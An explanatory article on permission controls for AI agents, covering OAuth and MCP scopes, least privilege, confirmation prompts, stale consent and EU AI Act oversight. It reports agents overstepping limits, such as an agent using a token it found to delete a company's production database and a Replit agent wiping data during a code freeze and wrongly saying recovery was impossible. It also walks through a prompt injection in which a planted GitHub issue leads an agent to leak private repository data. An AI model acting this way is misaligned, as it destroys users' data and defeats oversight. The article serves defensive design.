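# Permission controls for AI agents: confirmation prompts, scoped access, limits on action, and revocation

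## How an AI agent gets its authority and the four controls on it

Permission controls for AI agents let people limit what an AI system can do with the accounts, files and services they have connected to it. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. The user describes the task in ordinary language, and a large language model works towards it by calling tools in a loop. For example, it might search a mailbox, read a message and write a file, using each result to choose the next step. Each step requires authority over somebody's mailbox or disk, and four kinds of control limit that authority. A person can confirm an action before it runs, an administrator can restrict which data and systems the agent can reach, rules can limit what the agent does with them, and whoever gave the permission can revoke it.

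*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that agents reach resources through access controls that engineers designed for people and conventional services. Following a small request from start to finish shows where these controls suit agents poorly.

### From a sentence to a service

Suppose a developer uses a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that hosts software projects. Each project is kept in a repository, where people post bug reports and requests as "issues". The developer asks the assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository.

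The sentence goes to the planner, the part of the agent that breaks a task into steps and selects a tool for each. In practice, the planner is a language model inside a program that runs it repeatedly. The planner also receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. It outputs a tool call, which is a single request to a program or service, with its arguments. The call might name a tool for listing issues and supply the repository's name and the status "open". The application passes the call to a tool server, a program that converts it into a request in GitHub's format. The tool server attaches a credential (the token, key or session with which the agent exercises its permissions) and sends the request to GitHub, which checks what the credential allows. If the credential covers reading issues in that repository, GitHub returns their text. The application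 adds the text to the planner's input, and the planner either makes another call or writes the summary.

The developer's request doesn't reach GitHub, which checks a credential that would look the same if the developer had asked for something else. The planner has the request, but Parkinson and colleagues note that tool interfaces rarely show it how much authority it holds or how much each alternative would require. Much of the difficulty in controlling agents' permissions comes from this separation between information about the task and information about permissions.

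An agent can get its authority in two ways. The developer may delegate it, so that the agent acts on the developer's behalf with some or all of the developer's access. Or an organisation may give authority to the agent's own identity, an account with its own roles, as a company might for an agent that sorts incoming support tickets at night with nobody logged in. Microsoft says in its guidance for companies that deploy agents that teams often fail to establish whether they are using one of these or a mixture. The source of authority determines who is accountable when an agent deletes the wrong thing and whose approval the deletion needed. If a team has not established it, investigators may be able to see in a log which tool the agent called but not work out who authorised the call.

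A permission is an authorised operation on a particular resource, which Parkinson and colleagues represent as a pair, such as (read issues, repository A) or (write code, repository A). A grant is a decision that gives the agent one or more permissions, and a credential is what the agent presents to use them. Scope is the set of operations and resources that a credential or a rule covers. Effective authority is everything the agent can cause to happen at a given moment, directly or through its tools, and it can be much larger than the grant. If the developer lets an agent run a deployment script that contains an administrator's key, the agent's effective authority includes whatever the script can do with that key, even though nobody decided to make the agent an administrator. Combining connections also enlarges effective authority. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email,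 files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk by itself, but together they let the agent link data and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

### OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

Delegation usually works through OAuth, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) specified for web services long before there were agents to use it. Before OAuth, a person who wanted one application to use data on another service had to give it their password. The application then had all the access the password allowed, and the person could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other application as well. OAuth replaces the password with a token. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photographs she keeps on a photo-sharing site. The printing service sends her browser to an authorisation server that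 the photo site trusts, where she logs in and approves the request. The authorisation server sends back a code, which the printing service exchanges for an access token. The photo site checks the token before it releases the photographs, and the printing service never sees her password. Because the token has a particular scope and lifetime, she can grant only part of her own access, and she can cut off one application without affecting the others. A refresh token allows the application to obtain a new access token when the old one expires. A program that acts for itself, with no user present, can obtain a token with its own credentials, which suits an agent that has its own identity.

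OAuth suits a printing service better than it suits an agent. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that users consent only once, when they grant access, while an agent may act hundreds of calls later. Someone who gives a printing service access to her photographs knows what it will do with them, but a developer who connects an assistant to GitHub on Monday approves a scope of access before giving the assistant its tasks later in the week.

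The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an AI application gets a list of tools from a tool server, calls them and receives the results. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The current revision, of 28 July 2026, is the largest since the launch, according to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). MCP specifies much less about permission. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call and that applications should show confirmation prompts, but it leaves the form of interaction to whoever builds the application. Tool servers, however, must validate inputs and implement access controls. The MCP architecture document (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes the host, the application that runs the agent,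 responsible for enforcing consent and security policy. Products that use MCP can therefore range from asking for approval before every call to never asking.

Authorisation in MCP is optional as well. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth 2.1 for tool servers that an application reaches over the web. A tool server on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from the environment, which in practice means whatever keys the user has left there. With OAuth, the specification encourages small scopes. A tool server can name the scopes that a request requires, and the client (the part of the host that talks to that server) should ask for those. A tool server must also reject any token that the authorisation server issued for a different tool server. If the server names no scopes, the client asks for everything on the server's published list, which works well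 only if the operator has kept the list short. When a later call needs more, the client requests the old and new scopes together, so the token's scopes tend to grow as the work goes on.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, by which a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. This is mainly to limit the damage a program can do when it goes wrong. For the developer's request, least privilege would mean read access to the issues of one repository, though a common kind of GitHub token gives access to every repository the user can reach. The paper also describes an early form of the confirmation prompt, called a "prescript", which is a rule that people must follow before they get access, so that someone has a chance to judge whether the access is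 needed.

Least privilege concerns how much power a program has. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can go wrong when a program legitimately needs its power but someone else directs how it is used. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

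Hardy could not trace the problem to a faulty line of code. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence on its own directory, and no way to mark which one it was using for each write. Checking file names inside the compiler would have been a poor fix, because the directory held other sensitive files and someone might have good reason to write there. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so the two could not be mixed up. A trusted program that someone steers into using its power on their behalf is still called a confused deputy. Security guidance from the Model Context Protocol project warns of a modern case, in which attackers exploit the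 stored record of an earlier consent to gain access through an intermediary server without the user's proper approval.

Both problems are harder with agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app's developer chooses its permissions in advance, and because the app has a settled purpose and fixed code, other people can check that the permissions match the purpose. An agent has only the task that the user types. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a service similar to GitHub, that the work is done. Least privilege here means the agent can open that issue and write in its comment box, but can't access anything else in the account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read but no longer needs to write. Clearing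 the agent's context and working out the permissions again is safe, but it discards what the agent has gathered. Adjusting the permissions midway means deciding on them while the context already contains text from strangers. No one can inspect the program beforehand either, because the agent assembles its sequence of calls as it runs, and one result can change the next step.

Text from strangers is probably the worst problem. Anyone who can post an issue can include an instruction to the agent, such as to copy the contents of a private repository into a public comment. Prompt injection is text planted in content the agent reads that steers it away from the user's task. This closely resembles the Tymshare case, since the issue's author has no access to the private repository, but the agent does, and GitHub receives a valid credential. Prompt injection is hard to eliminate because agents are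 useful partly because they act on what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a benign version, in which an agent sent to summarise one issue finds that it depends on another and summarises both. An attack differs in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor means of establishing an instruction's source.

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Overreach is any action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised, whatever its cause. It can result from a vague request, or from a plan in which deleting a file seemed like a sensible step. Limiting an agent's effective authority helps against both planted text and mistakes, because the limit works regardless of why the agent acted.

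### Where the four controls sit

Return to the developer's request, and suppose that after reading a planted instruction the planner proposes to post a comment containing private code.

The host can check whether an action is allowed after the planner proposes it and before it reaches the tool server. With a confirmation prompt, a person sees the proposed action and allows or denies it. In classifier review, a second AI model makes that decision instead.

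The agent's access depends on choices somebody made earlier, including the scope of its credential and the setup of its sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent can use. If the token covers a single repository and the agent has no other route to the private one, it cannot reach the private code, even if someone carelessly clicks "allow".

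Limits on action determine what the agent may do within the repository, such as whether it can read, comment on or delete an issue. Standing rules, set in advance, allow a given kind of action, block it or send it to a person for approval. For example, they might allow all reading, send comments to the developer and block deletion. The host, the tool server or the service can check each call against the rules, and can examine the call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Limits on reach and action overlap (a read-only token restricts both), but the distinction is useful because an agent confined to the right repository can still damage it.

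A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission before it would have ended by itself. Revocation can stop an action only if it happens before the commit, the moment when the action takes lasting effect in the service that carries it out. Once GitHub has published the comment, cancelling the token prevents further comments but does not remove that one.

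Each of these questions has to be answered separately. A developer who lets an agent list issues has not decided how many repositories the token opens, or whether it will still work next month. Few people in the field would rely on one control alone, but they disagree about which to rely on most. Some think a person should decide on consequential actions, because users know best what they meant. Microsoft puts the agent's identity and a tight scope first, and warns against trusting assurances that "the agent will only do X". Christodorescu and colleagues want deterministic checks outside the model, arguing that an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases in which a 99% reliable check fails. Those who favour classifier review expect a second model to judge each action in context without stopping the work to ask a person. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a small baseline of authority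 and leasing it anything further at a cost the planner can see, though they leave open how well that would work in practice.

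## Why a confirmation screen can sit on top of broad permissions

When the coding assistant in the GitHub example proposes a comment, the developer sees the text and clicks "allow" or "deny". The click decides only whether that comment is posted. Either way, the agent's token still covers the same operations on the same repositories. If the developer denies the comment, the agent can still propose another one or put the same text in a pull request (a proposed code change, posted for others to review). Approving an action and limiting the agent's permissions are separate decisions. People usually make them at different times and on different screens, and in a company different people may make them.

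A confirmation prompt could make up for a broad token if the host showed the user every action before it ran and the user judged each one correctly. Good judgement is already a lot to ask, given that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the prompts they see. Even a careful user can judge only what the host displays, and much of what an agent can do never appears on the screen.

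### What one GitHub token allows

Parkinson and colleagues compare the access an agent gets with the access it needs when a developer connects it to GitHub's own MCP server. The developer uses a personal access token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. With a "classic" token, the older of GitHub's two kinds, the developer picks from a list of broad scopes. The scope named "repo" covers reading and writing code, including in private repositories. It makes some 40 tools available to the agent, 16 of which can make changes. The tools work on any repository the developer can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

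In the paper's worked example, the developer has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. The token permits about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which about 800 can change something, and the task needs two. This count is crude, since deleting a file matters more than adding a label, but it shows why prompts can't close the gap between what the token permits and what the task needs. Even if the developer denied every write the agent proposed, the token would still permit all 800.

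GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* warns that a classic token reaches all of a user's personal repositories and every repository in the organisations they have access to. Someone who gives an assistant a classic token for a hobby project may therefore also give it access to their employer's code. Classic tokens can also last indefinitely. GitHub removes those unused for a year, but an agent that works every week keeps its token in use.

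GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens as the alternative. The developer chooses which repositories the token covers and what it may do there, and an organisation's administrators can set approval policies for tokens that access its resources. A token with read-only access to one repository would be enough for the summary.

The drawback is that the developer's next task may be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the task after that may involve another repository. The developer would have to change tokens each time, whereas a classic token with the "repo" scope works for all of these tasks. Some work also requires a classic token, because outside collaborators on an organisation's repository can't use the newer kind for it and a few GitHub operations don't accept it. So convenience explains much of the excess authority that agents hold, but not quite all of it.

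GitHub (2026) has since changed its MCP server to hide any tool that a classic token's scopes don't cover, which reduces clutter and avoids failed calls. The list still isn't limited to the tools a task needs, so when the developer asks for a summary, it includes every tool that the "repo" scope covers.

Excess authority can persist unnoticed for years because, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, the people who hold it never use most of it. A developer who has a broad token but only reads issues causes no trouble with it, but an agent using that token to read the same issues may come across an instruction to use the token's other permissions.

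### The private-repository leak

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an agent can be made to leak private data it has access to. The company's researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue on a public repository, so they posted one containing instructions to gather information about the author. They then connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop app to the account through GitHub's MCP server and asked it to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, retrieved data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one, where anybody could read it. The pull request included the names of private projects, the account owner's plan to move to South America and their salary.

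Invariant Labs sells software that detects such attacks, and it used its own demonstration repositories, so the result shows that the attack works but not how often it happens. The requests to read the private data and to publish it both came with a valid credential. The researchers stress that the fault is not in the server's code and that GitHub can't fix it with a server patch.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that developers can avoid the leak by checking every action. Invariant Labs expects that many won't check, because they have already chosen "Always Allow". Even a user who had kept the prompts on would have had to notice that some of several similar requests to read from GitHub named the wrong repository, or that the text of the pull request came from somewhere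 private.

A fine-grained token that could only read the public repository would have stopped the attack at two points. The agent could still have read the planted issue, but GitHub would have refused to open the private repositories or create the pull request, whether or not anyone was paying attention.

GitHub (2025) also added a "lockdown mode" to its MCP server to keep the planted text from the agent. In this mode, the agent sees content in public repositories only from people with permission to change the code. If anyone else wrote an issue, the tool that reads it returns an error. This removes the easiest route for an attacker, but in projects where strangers file most bug reports, the agent can't summarise most of them. The token also stays as broad as before, so the setting gives no protection if the agent goes wrong for some other reason.

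### How actions get past the prompt

Some actions never trigger a prompt. A host asks the user to confirm tool calls, but one tool call can start a program whose own requests don't go back through the host. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* give the example of a program that sends grades to Canvas, a system universities use to run courses. The request to Canvas is not a tool call, so none of the agent's permission rules apply to it, and the operating system can't check whether a grade is correct. Similarly, a developer who approves a deployment script sees one line in the prompt, but the script may contact a dozen services. And when an agent runs on a schedule at night, nobody is there to answer a prompt.

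Users can also choose to see fewer prompts. Cursor's *Run modes* describes the options in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. One mode immediately runs any action on an approved list. Another runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without a prompt if the editor can confine them to a sandbox. A mode called "Run Everything" has neither prompts nor a sandbox. The agent has the same credentials in all of these modes.

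The most familiar way to stop the prompts is the "always allow" button. In the data company Snowflake's coding agent, clicking it means the agent never asks about that tool again on that machine, though a few tools still prompt every time (*Permission modes*). Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, explain why approving a tool by name grants such broad access. In their example, a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The agent needs to search the sales folder for a price, and the user, tired of prompts, clicks "always allow" for the search tool. Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's whole home directory. The host checks only the tool's name, finds it on the approved list and lets the search run. The agent can then email what it found using a mail tool that the user has also approved.

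Some hosts can restrict an "always allow" choice to one project folder. Li and colleagues point out that this limits when the approval applies but not where the tool can look. An agent working in a sales folder, for example, may search without asking, and the search can still cover the home directory. A single approval for a file tool may also cover both listing and deleting files. Li and colleagues propose tying approvals to a call's arguments as well as to the tool.

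A standing rule written by hand can be wider still. Claude Code users can write rules that let particular shell commands run without a prompt, and a developer who often runs Python programs might allow every command that begins with "python". The rule names only one tool, but Python is an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives, including code that deletes files, reads keys or sends data over the internet. Anthropic regards such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing any command.

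Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had interpreter rules. Anthropic doesn't say whether those are percentages of all active users, but if they are, as the sum of 48% suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one that permits almost anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some time either switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

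Anthropic released these numbers to support its move from prompts to review by a second model, so it had a reason to present prompts as failing. The numbers also show which settings people used, not whether any harm resulted. Some of the sessions without prompts may have run on disposable machines with nothing valuable on them, and the company gives no breakdown. Still, the figures come from actual use rather than a survey, and they make it hard to argue that a prompt in the product's default settings is good evidence of what its users' agents can do without asking.

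The remaining gap arises because the user consents only once, when first connecting an account. Li and colleagues note that someone who lets an agent use GitHub's tools to review one public issue may in effect authorise it to use every repository those tools can reach. The user may accept this broad connection because they expect the agent to ask before doing anything important, while the service may carry out each later request without asking because the user has already approved the connection.

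### PocketOS: a token for web addresses that could delete a database

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes how the company, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its data in April 2026. Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched login details. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. It used the token to send Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the production database, which held the live bookings, was gone. The backups that PocketOS relied on were in the same volume and were deleted too.

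Crane restored the service from a three-month-old copy, and his customers spent a Saturday rebuilding reservations from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Nobody had given the agent permission to delete volumes. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for his services, and he says Railway never warned him that the token could do anything else. But the token was in a file the agent could read, so the agent could do anything the token allowed.

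The two men disagree about whether Crane could have made a narrower token. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited and that each one gives complete control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a project token can cover just one environment, such as staging. He concedes that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Both have a point, because the tokens Abdelwahab lists are restricted by where they work, while Crane wanted one restricted by what it does, to web addresses only. Even so, a token confined to staging should have kept the agent away from live bookings.

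A confirmation step was missing too. When a person asked to delete a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before deleting it so the person could change their mind, but it deleted the volume immediately if the request came from a program. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to programs.

Neither account says which mode Cursor was running in, so it isn't clear why the editor didn't ask Crane first. A confirmation prompt might not have helped much anyway. The agent's command contains a web address, the token and the volume's identifier (a string beginning "3d2c42fb"), and nothing in it indicates that the volume holds live data. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but a busy developer looking at that command could easily have made the same guess.

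### Replit: a code freeze that was only an instruction

Crane's project also had written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. An earlier deletion shows more plainly that an agent can break such rules when nothing enforces them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with the agent on Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. On the ninth day he had a code freeze in place, meaning he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent still ran a database-restructuring command on the live database, which erased records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies, according to the UT Austin slides.

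SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". He was in effect asking for a confirmation prompt, but his request went to the model as text, and no program outside the model held the command back until he had seen it. A real prompt would have had a good chance of working here. Because a freeze was in force, Lemkin could have denied any proposed change without working out which database it affected.

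UT Austin's slides describe the missing controls. No check in code blocked the command during the freeze, and no person approved the exact change before it ran. A single credential also reached both the development database, where mistakes do little harm, and the production database. With separate credentials, the agent could have damaged only test data, even if it had ignored every instruction.

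Li and colleagues also cite the PocketOS deletion, along with an agent that deleted a researcher's emails against explicit instructions. They conclude that instructions in ordinary language are not enforceable authorisation. Such instructions can still make a bad action less likely, though nobody knows how many deletions they have prevented, because the news doesn't cover agents that follow their instructions. But an instruction works only if the model follows it, and limits on authority are meant for the cases when it doesn't.

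Lemkin got his data back, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes several changes that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, which limits what the agent can reach whether or not anyone is watching. It also improved its system for restoring earlier versions and started work on a "planning-only" mode, in which a user can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Customers who want a code freeze would be able to switch this mode on.

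## The case for asking a person before consequential actions

Replit's agent restructured a live database because nothing held its command back until Lemkin had seen it. People who favour human approval want a program outside the model to pause the agent before the few actions with serious consequences, since a prompt for every file it reads would tire users. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running.

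Even companies that are moving away from confirmation prompts still see a use for them. Anthropic now has a second model review most of Claude Code's actions by default, but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the second model's review is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of such changes.

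### What a person adds

Users leave out details that seem obvious to them, so an agent has to guess. Anthropic gives two examples adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that fitted a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster, which could have belonged to somebody else.

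A rule about deletion wouldn't settle either case, because both users did want something removed. A second model reviewing the action would have to interpret the same ambiguous sentence. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewing model had let through and found that in most cases the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it, which the user could have clarified in a few seconds.

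A prompt that offers only "allow" and "deny" makes poor use of what the user knows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that offer more options. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person edit an action's arguments before approving it, and Devin, a coding agent, lets the reviewer comment on a plan. With an edit option, the user in Anthropic's example could have removed the shared branches from the list and approved the rest.

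An agent's wrong guess matters most when nobody can undo the result. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) argues that once a payment or message has gone out, later records can compensate for it but can't reverse it, so the check has to happen before the action. The paper applies this to disclosure too, even through a nominally read-only tool call. For example, a search query sent to an outside service may contain confidential text. Products that never ask for confirmation before read-only calls can therefore miss some irreversible actions.

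UT Austin's slides sort actions by consequence and reversibility. An agent may inspect logs and run tests automatically, and only has to notify someone of a draft pull request. Sending an email, publishing a grade or deploying software requires a person to approve the exact action. Deleting data requires two people, or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks and a review afterwards. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar scheme. Rules block forbidden actions and allow low-risk ones, and people review only the rest, because those who get too many prompts start approving by reflex. Larger, less frequent questions may hold their attention better, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, a far higher share than for individual prompts.

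*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project directories without asking. They need confirmation before they submit a workflow or write anywhere else in the home directory. The developers added the home directory rule after trying out the system, because an agent that can write there without asking might change its own permission settings.

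The remaining argument is that someone must answer for what the agent does. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives the example of an employee who asks her company's assistant for access to a dashboard. If the assistant grants it through a shared administrator account, the log shows only that account, not who requested or approved the access. An approval step records who approved it, but that record is much less useful if the person clicked "allow" on a command they couldn't interpret.

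### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

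Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context. This could mean monitoring with the power to intervene, and doesn't have to include a confirmation prompt before each action. The article comes closest to compulsory confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people on camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

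None of these duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review (2026), those systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. An agent that screens job applicants may well fall under Article 14, but a coding assistant doing ordinary software work probably won't.

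*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers, because over-reliance also depends on a system's design and the setting where people use it. The paper also predicts that a duty to make people "aware" of a bias will be hard to enforce. A company can warn its reviewers about automation bias in one sentence, but showing them something they can judge takes more work.

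### What a sound prompt contains

UT Austin's slides contrast two ways of handing work to an agent. In one, the agent gets live credentials and the goal "fix grades and notify everyone", so the person has agreed before the agent decides whose grades to change and whom to notify. In the other, the agent prepares the action without running it, and the person approves the finished request.

The slides' example is a make-up quiz. The request identifies the course, the quiz, the one student who will take it, and the opening and closing times. It includes a hash of the questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. It also lists the preconditions that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished. A payment request would also need the amount and the payee. By this standard, a useful prompt before the PocketOS deletion would have shown that the volume held live bookings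 and their backups.

In the slides' design, the approval covers only this request, works once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before acting, the program checks again that the questions are the same and that nobody has started the quiz. If anything has changed, the program stops and prepares a new request. It also stops if nobody is available to answer the request.

The details in a confirmation prompt must come from the request that will run, since an agent's own summary can leave something out, either by mistake or because planted text has steered the agent. Kodathala and colleagues cite released products that executed a different action from the one the person had approved. In the defence they built, the agent sends its tool call to a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway turns the call into a structured description, builds the prompt from that description and executes only the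 version it has stored. The agent may add an explanation, which the prompt shows in a box marked as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the prompt with 15 current language models in place of human reviewers. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's version. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. The result supports basing the prompt on the real request, but because the test used only models, it doesn't show how often a person would notice a problem.

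An exact description of the next action may still not tell the user enough to decide whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all as expected, so the user can see the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

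Hossain and colleagues therefore want the prompt to quote the user's original restriction and show the exact action from a trusted record. It should also state the combined consequence of the action and the earlier steps, with links to the evidence. In the invoice case, the user sees that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, then decides whether sending it would break the restriction.

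Eighty unpaid volunteers each saw one of four versions of the prompt, with 20 people per version. Those who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact arguments lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. With the full design, which organised the same facts around the consequence, the rate was 24.2%. This last difference is uncertain, because the plausible range after statistical adjustment included no effect. The fuller prompts also took longer, with a median of 33 seconds per decision for the full design and 16 for the short description. A developer might accept that delay before a deployment but is unlikely to tolerate it dozens of times a day.

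### Stale consent

Even an accurate prompt can go out of date while the person is reading it. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, an ICML 2026 machine-learning paper, calls this "stale consent". The person approves a call, but the same call then has a different effect because something it refers to has changed.

Suppose a user approves an email to a mailing list with five members, and someone adds a sixth before the agent sends it. The call still names the same list, but the message now also goes to a person the user never considered. The other causes in the paper are similar. A request to delete every account that matches a query can delete more accounts if the query runs again later. An argument the agent left blank takes its value from a default, which may have changed. A pointer such as "latest version" may lead to a different file.

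The paper's remedy is a program called EffectGuard, which sits between the agent and its tools and works with any model. It first does a trial run of a risky action to find its effect. The prompt shows that effect, so in the email example the user would see five addresses instead of the name of a list. Just before the action runs, EffectGuard works out the effect again and checks that it still falls within what the user approved. The email wouldn't go out if someone had added a sixth address to the list, but it still could if someone had removed one of the five, because the effect would then be narrower than what the user approved.

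The researchers tested EffectGuard on 1,377 valid tool calls that language models had proposed in four simulated settings. When approval applied to the tool, the session or the arguments as written, 7.8% of the proposals led to unsafe effects broader than the user had approved. With EffectGuard, none did, and it blocked no harmless actions. Snapshot locking, which ties an approval to the state of the data when the approval was given, also prevented every unsafe effect, but it blocked harmless actions too.

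Showing the actual values instead of names and aliases is a simpler fix. It worked well where it could be used, but that was only 49.0% of cases, and some unsafe effects still got through when a pointer or default changed. Tools that accept references such as list names created many more opportunities for stale consent than tools that require concrete values, so a developer can avoid part of the problem by making the agent supply the actual addresses instead of a list name.

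The 7.8% comes from controlled settings chosen to study this failure, so it is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary products. EffectGuard also works only if it can find out what an action would do without doing it. That is feasible for a database query, but many outside services have no trial mode.

The data could still change between the final check and the commit. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system called EffectMatch that narrows this gap by running the command inside a database transaction and holding the transaction open. EffectMatch compares the changes the command made with the approved ones, by type of operation, table and number of writes, and reverses the command's changes if they don't match. This works only where a service can hold changes before they become final, so it doesn't work for sending an email.

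Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, states the requirement more generally. An approval from earlier in the task should count when the agent commits the action only if it is still fresh, still refers to the same effect, and is still valid, since the person may have withdrawn it.

### Proof that a person approved

The case for asking depends on a person answering the prompt, but an agent that controls a web browser can also click buttons meant for its user. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) studied this with cookie notices, which ask visitors whether a website may track them. In 24,120 trials, agents running on six models from 2024 and 2025 had ordinary tasks to do, such as checking the weather or shopping, on mock websites where a notice blocked the page.

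With no instruction about privacy, the agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they explicitly answered the notice. When told to deny all cookies, they still accepted in 14.4%, with rates ranging from 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 46.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Acceptance also depended on the design of the notice. Without a privacy instruction, agents accepted cookies 92.0% of the time on the standard notice but only 24.6% of the time on one with a banner about the consequences.

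Cookie notices are minor, newer models may handle them better, and the agents had a reason to accept because the notice blocked their task. But an agent working in a user's browser could also encounter a prompt to connect another account or approve a deployment. If the prompt requires only a click, the service can't tell whether the user or the agent clicked, and the user may never learn that the prompt appeared.

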